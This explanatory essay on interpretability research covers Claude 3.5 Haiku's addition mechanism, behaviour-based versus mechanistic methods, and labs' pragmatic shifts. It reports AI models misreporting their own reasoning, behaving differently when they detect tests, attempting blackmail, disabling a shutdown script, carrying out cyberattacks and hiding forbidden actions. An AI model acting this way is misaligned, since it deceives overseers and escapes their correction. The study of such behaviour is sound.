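Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59, but its description of how it does so doesn't match its actual calculation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the calculation with the method they used for Dallas and Austin and found two parallel paths.

```
near 36 + near 60 ───────▶ sum is near 92 ───┐

├──▶ 95
ends in 6 + ends in 9 ───▶ sum ends in 5 ────┘
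```

The upper path estimates the size of the sum, at about 92. The lower path finds the last digit, 5, much as someone would with a memorised table of one-digit sums. Each path alone leaves several possible answers, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes, since its explanations imitate those in its training text.

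### Four questions about one sum

Someone who only wants to know whether Haiku will add correctly should study its behaviour. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so it is practical to test every sum. Knowing about the two paths wouldn't give a better measure of its accuracy than those tests.

A mistake is harder to explain. Suppose the model had answered 85. If it had used the method it described, it must have failed to carry the 1. If it had used the two paths, its estimate may have been too low. An estimate of 88, for example, would lead to 85, the closest number to 88 that ends in 5. A second sum could help distinguish these explanations. For 32 + 57, which requires no carrying, a model that fails to carry would still answer 89, but a model whose estimates are 7 too low would answer 79.

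A more direct test would be an intervention that replaces the last-digit features with those for numbers that end in 3 and 1. Carrying would then give 84, because 3 + 1 leaves nothing to carry. The two paths should give 94, the number closest to 92 that ends in 4.

Features also help engineers decide what to change, because they show what else a repair might affect. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active in many texts that aren't about arithmetic. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. An engineer who altered the feature to fix addition errors might therefore introduce wrong dates into bibliographies. For a user who just needs the right sum, it is simpler to give the model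 a calculator.

To judge whether the model's own account is trustworthy, we need to compare what it writes with what happens inside it. Carrying is a valid way to add 36 and 59, so checking the arithmetic in the explanation wouldn't reveal that the model didn't carry. Haiku's accounts are sometimes accurate. When it calculated the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, its internal steps matched the ones it wrote down. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph suggested that it was guessing.

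### The case for starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers too often start with a model's internals. People want to know how to steer language models, when to trust them, how to predict them, and whether we owe them anything. One popular approach is to list the defining features of a belief, desire or intention, then search the model's activations for something with those features. Friedman and Duede think this approach is too fragile to answer such questions by itself.

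Believing something is different from merely accepting it. During a busy lunch, a waiter might treat a cup as clean without believing that it is, but check it carefully for a customer with an allergy. Beliefs are supposed to depend on evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A probe that detects which statements a model treats as true could be detecting either. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does.

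Friedman and Duede take a second argument from a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field, and they adjust the field when another fish's signal interferes. Scientists first studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly came from other fish trying to communicate, while prey produced much narrower ones. Experiments with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

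This is a good argument for starting with behaviour, but the scientists then used what they saw to choose a better experiment on the mechanism. The feature for numbers that end in 6 and 9 is a similar case. Someone who had tested it only on sums would have given it too narrow a label. Reading the other texts that activate it led to a broader one.

Friedman and Duede accept that work on mechanisms may produce important results, but they doubt it will provide the largest part of the explanation. They recommend testing models across many kinds of conversation while varying the training and standing instructions, prompts, available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see.

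The main reply is that the same behaviour can have different causes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. The model might have become better behaved or better at noticing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

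That result needs some care, because changing activations can have side effects. Several other vectors stopped the model from writing that it was in a test but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail. Friedman and Duede could also argue that the tests were too artificial and that more realistic ones would have revealed the problem. They mention that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. But realistic tests become harder to build as models get better at recognising tests.

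In another case, behaviour was enough to explain what a model did. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it it would be shut down before it had finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. When the researchers read the model's written reasoning, they found it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. After they added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

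Observing a language model's behaviour can often distinguish between two possible causes if someone thinks of a situation where they would have different effects, but it can't distinguish between mechanisms that give the same output for every input.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar inputs

We can try every input for two-digit sums, but not for most of the tasks people give language models. The test with prices in lira, mentioned earlier, was part of a larger study of unfamiliar inputs, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). The study used five tasks, including recalling facts and following instructions, to compare causal variables with other ways of predicting when a model will be right.

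Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a variable that researchers have already located with distributed alignment search. For prices, the variable might record how the price compares with the limits. The method then has three steps:

1. Run the model on an unfamiliar input, such as a question with prices in lira, and note its answer.
2. Copy the variable's value from that run into runs on several familiar inputs, such as questions with prices in dollars.
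3. Measure how strongly the model now favours the answer it gave in step 1.

If the copied value produces that answer whatever the familiar input is, the model probably reached the answer by its usual method. If it doesn't, something else about the unfamiliar input must have affected the answer, which is then less likely to be right. In symbols, where *V* is the variable and *B* is everything else in the activations at that place, the method estimates

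*P*(answer | *V*) = average over *B* of *P*(answer | *V*, *B*).

This resembles the screening-off test, applied to one input at a time. A second method, value probing, measures how far the variable is from the boundary between two of its possible values, such as "above the limit" and "below the limit".

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own answer) and with probes trained on activations that had not been checked for an effect on the answer. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

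On familiar inputs, the causal methods did about as well as confidence or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs they did clearly better, and counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods.

This is some of the best evidence that causal variables are useful for more than explaining results after the fact. But the method needs a variable someone has already found, whereas using the model's confidence does not. Huang and colleagues took their proposed algorithms from earlier research. The method also assumes that a model is usually right when it uses its normal algorithm and usually wrong when it doesn't. That assumption would fail for a model whose normal method of addition produces estimates that are too low.

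### Two laboratories change course

In the same December 2025 post, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. This means choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a measurable task on current models that tracks progress on that problem, and trying the simplest methods first.

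Part of the team's reasoning was that models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as deception and awareness of tests. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and partial understanding had proved enough for some purposes. The vector that worked best on Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't beat it despite years of research on them.

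Other reasons concern the results of the older approach. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features, but it was never clear what a somewhat lower error meant. The team also predicted that classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. It still regards autoencoders as good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person.

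Huang and colleagues' variables coped better with unfamiliar inputs than the autoencoder features in those classifiers. This may be because Huang and colleagues chose their variables by intervening on the model, while an autoencoder is trained to find features that reconstruct activations. However, nobody compared the two on the same tasks.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader questioned the change, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for, least of all within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if methods that look inside a model have to outperform simpler methods on practical tasks, researchers will keep the ones that do, whether or not they produce any understanding.

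Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and is also looking for new ways to describe what models are thinking at different levels of abstraction. Its research on the J-space and on personas fits the second aim.

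One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted.

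These reasons to work on urgent problems would apply whether or not networks divide neatly into parts. Some of Google DeepMind's reasons do bear on whether units exist. The persistent error of sparse autoencoders is evidence that a sparse list of features doesn't capture everything in the activations. The team also mentions self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates for a part that researchers disable. This makes units harder to test but doesn't show that they are absent. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious projects will succeed, and they don't want all such work to stop.

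### From usefulness to existence

We cannot safely infer whether a unit exists from whether it is useful.

Haiku's two paths don't help someone who can test all 10,000 sums, but they are still in the model. Similarly, if sparse autoencoders perform worse than a simple steering vector on a practical task, the comparison doesn't show whether they found the wrong directions or whether the right directions are unnecessary for that task.

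A useful vector may not correspond to a single causal unit. The vector that Lindsey's team subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 might represent one variable, "this is a test", or it might mix several variables that happen to push behaviour in the same direction, as the vector for desperation may do. Either kind of vector would have been enough to show that the model's perfect score was misleading.

A direction's usefulness is stronger evidence that it is a real unit when a direction that isn't one is less likely to be equally useful. Suppose we give a direction a 50% chance of being a real unit. If real units pass a steering test 90% of the time, and arbitrary directions tuned to pass it do so 60% of the time, then a pass raises the probability only to 60%. Now suppose we try the direction on a quite different task, where real units work 60% of the time and arbitrary directions 5%. Success would raise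 the probability from 50% to 92%, even though real units often fail at this task.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why success on a new task can count for much more than a high score on the original one. For example, researchers found Haiku's feature for numbers that end in 6 and 9 in a simple sum, then used it to change the date in a citation. Allowing predictions about new cases in this way is also close to what makes something a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

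### Whether networks contain explanations

Pluralists hold that different ways of dividing a network into parts suit different purposes, and that none is privileged. Research on addition gives this view some support. The circles and small rules that researchers found in other language models overlap with Haiku's two paths. For example, a circle that repeats every 10 numbers tracks the last digit, as the lower path does.

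Realists hold that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of how the network computes its outputs from the structures it has learned. In their terms, a proposed explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Haiku's story about carrying the 1 is only behaviourally faithful.

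Networks can handle inputs that weren't in their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that to do this, a network must have picked up regularities in the world. Regularities make things compressible, so the network's internal structure should allow a compressed account of what it does. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

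The argument is weakest where it moves from regularities in the world to structure in the network. A network that generalises must compute something with a short description, but its method may take longer to describe. For example, the rule for addition fits on one line, but Haiku adds by combining rough estimates with something like a table of digits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules, and claim only that some networks have learned genuine algorithms.

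Their definition also allows more than one good explanation of the same network. The complete list of activations matches the network perfectly at every layer, but it is too long to be an explanation, and any shorter account must give up some accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". A rough account might be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee of safety would need a much more precise one. They agree that the best explanation depends on people's goals and on the concepts people already have.

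They also limit their claim to the network itself, which is only one part of the systems that people use. If a chatbot can call a calculator, whether it adds correctly may depend mostly on whether it makes the call. Even an accurate explanation of how the network adds without the calculator might then not explain the chatbot's answer.

Realism and pluralism are therefore largely compatible. A rough account of Haiku could say that it adds the two numbers, while a precise one could divide the two paths into dozens of features. Both could be true, and people could choose whichever suits their purpose. But judging by the graph, an account that says Haiku got 95 by carrying the 1 would be false at any level of precision.
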